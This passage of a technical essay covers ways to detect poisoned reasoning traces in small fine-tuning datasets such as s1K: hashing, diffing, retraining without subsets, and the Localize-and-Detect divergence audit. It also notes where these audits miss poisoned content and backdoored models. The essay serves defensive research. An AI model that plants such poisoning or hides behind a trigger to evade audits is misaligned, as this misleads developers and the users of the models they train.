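Once someone has reviewed a dataset, other developers can make sure they use that exact version. They can pin it, so that their training program requests a fixed version instead of the latest one. They can also check its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character in the file changes. This protects against someone who later takes over the owner's account and against altered copies under familiar names, provided that the developer got the correct hash from a trustworthy place.

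Hashing a dataset takes almost no work at any size, but a small dataset is more practical to review first. A hash only shows that the file hasn't changed, so if the reviewer missed ten tampered traces, everyone who uses the pinned version will train on them. Pinning also delays legitimate corrections.

Even without a review, comparing an old copy with the current file line by line would immediately identify ten altered traces, which would take about two and a half hours to read. The comparison fails if the attacker tampered with the first release. It is also useless between s1K and s1K-1.1, because every trace is different.

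A reviewed set might also be used as the reference for screening other datasets, which would make a missed trace more harmful. Han and colleagues report that five image defences of this type failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean examples were poisoned, which in s1K would be fewer than ten traces. One of the defences did worse than random with a single poisoned image among 100.

### Training on parts of the set

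A training run on s1K takes only 7 GPU hours, so a developer can feasibly leave out part of the data, retrain and compare the student models. Leaving out each of s1K's 51 subjects in turn would take about 357 GPU hours, less than the 394 that Muennighoff and colleagues needed for one run on their full pool of 59,000 examples.

If all ten tampered traces are in one subject, the student trained without that subject should stop recommending the textbook. If they are spread over the set, leaving out one subject won't remove them all. A student trained without a random tenth of the data would still see about nine of them, and one trained on a random half would see about five. The tampered programming examples in the OpenThoughts experiment were spread over many kinds of task, so leaving out one kind would have removed few of them.

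The developer also has to ask the right question, because two students can have the same benchmark scores and differ only when someone asks for a chemistry book. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) offers a way to search for such differences without knowing the attacker's topic. Its experiments are close to s1K in size, with most models trained on 1,000 clean instruction examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to include certain content whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a short verse.

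The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, on up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks. At each position in a text, the two models assign probabilities p and q to the possible next tokens. The audit measures how far apart these are by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i),$$

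which is zero when the models agree completely. It then takes the three tasks with the largest average divergence and samples answers from both models. If some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and never in the original's, the audit reports poisoning.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models. They report few false alarms on clean models and a detection rate that rises with the attack's success. But the method works only if the attacker's task is among those it checks. Judging by the 60% threshold, it might catch the textbook and the VPN brand, which appeared in 79% and 69% of answers. It would probably miss the two false ideas, which appeared in 43% and 22% and had no fixed wording.

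Reasoning students are also harder to check because training on s1K makes a model think at length about almost everything. Its probabilities would move on many tasks for harmless reasons, and the attacker's topic might not reach the top three. A better comparison might be a second student trained on regenerated traces for the same questions, since both would have learned to reason at length. No published test seems to have used this comparison.

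A backdoor is harder to find by comparing models, because its behaviour appears only if a prompt contains the trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions about a student's preferences made a judge suspicious in every evaluation of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on backdoored students. The paper recommends combining audits of the trained model with checks on the whole dataset and records of where the data came from. For a small dataset, those records can list who wrote or changed each trace.
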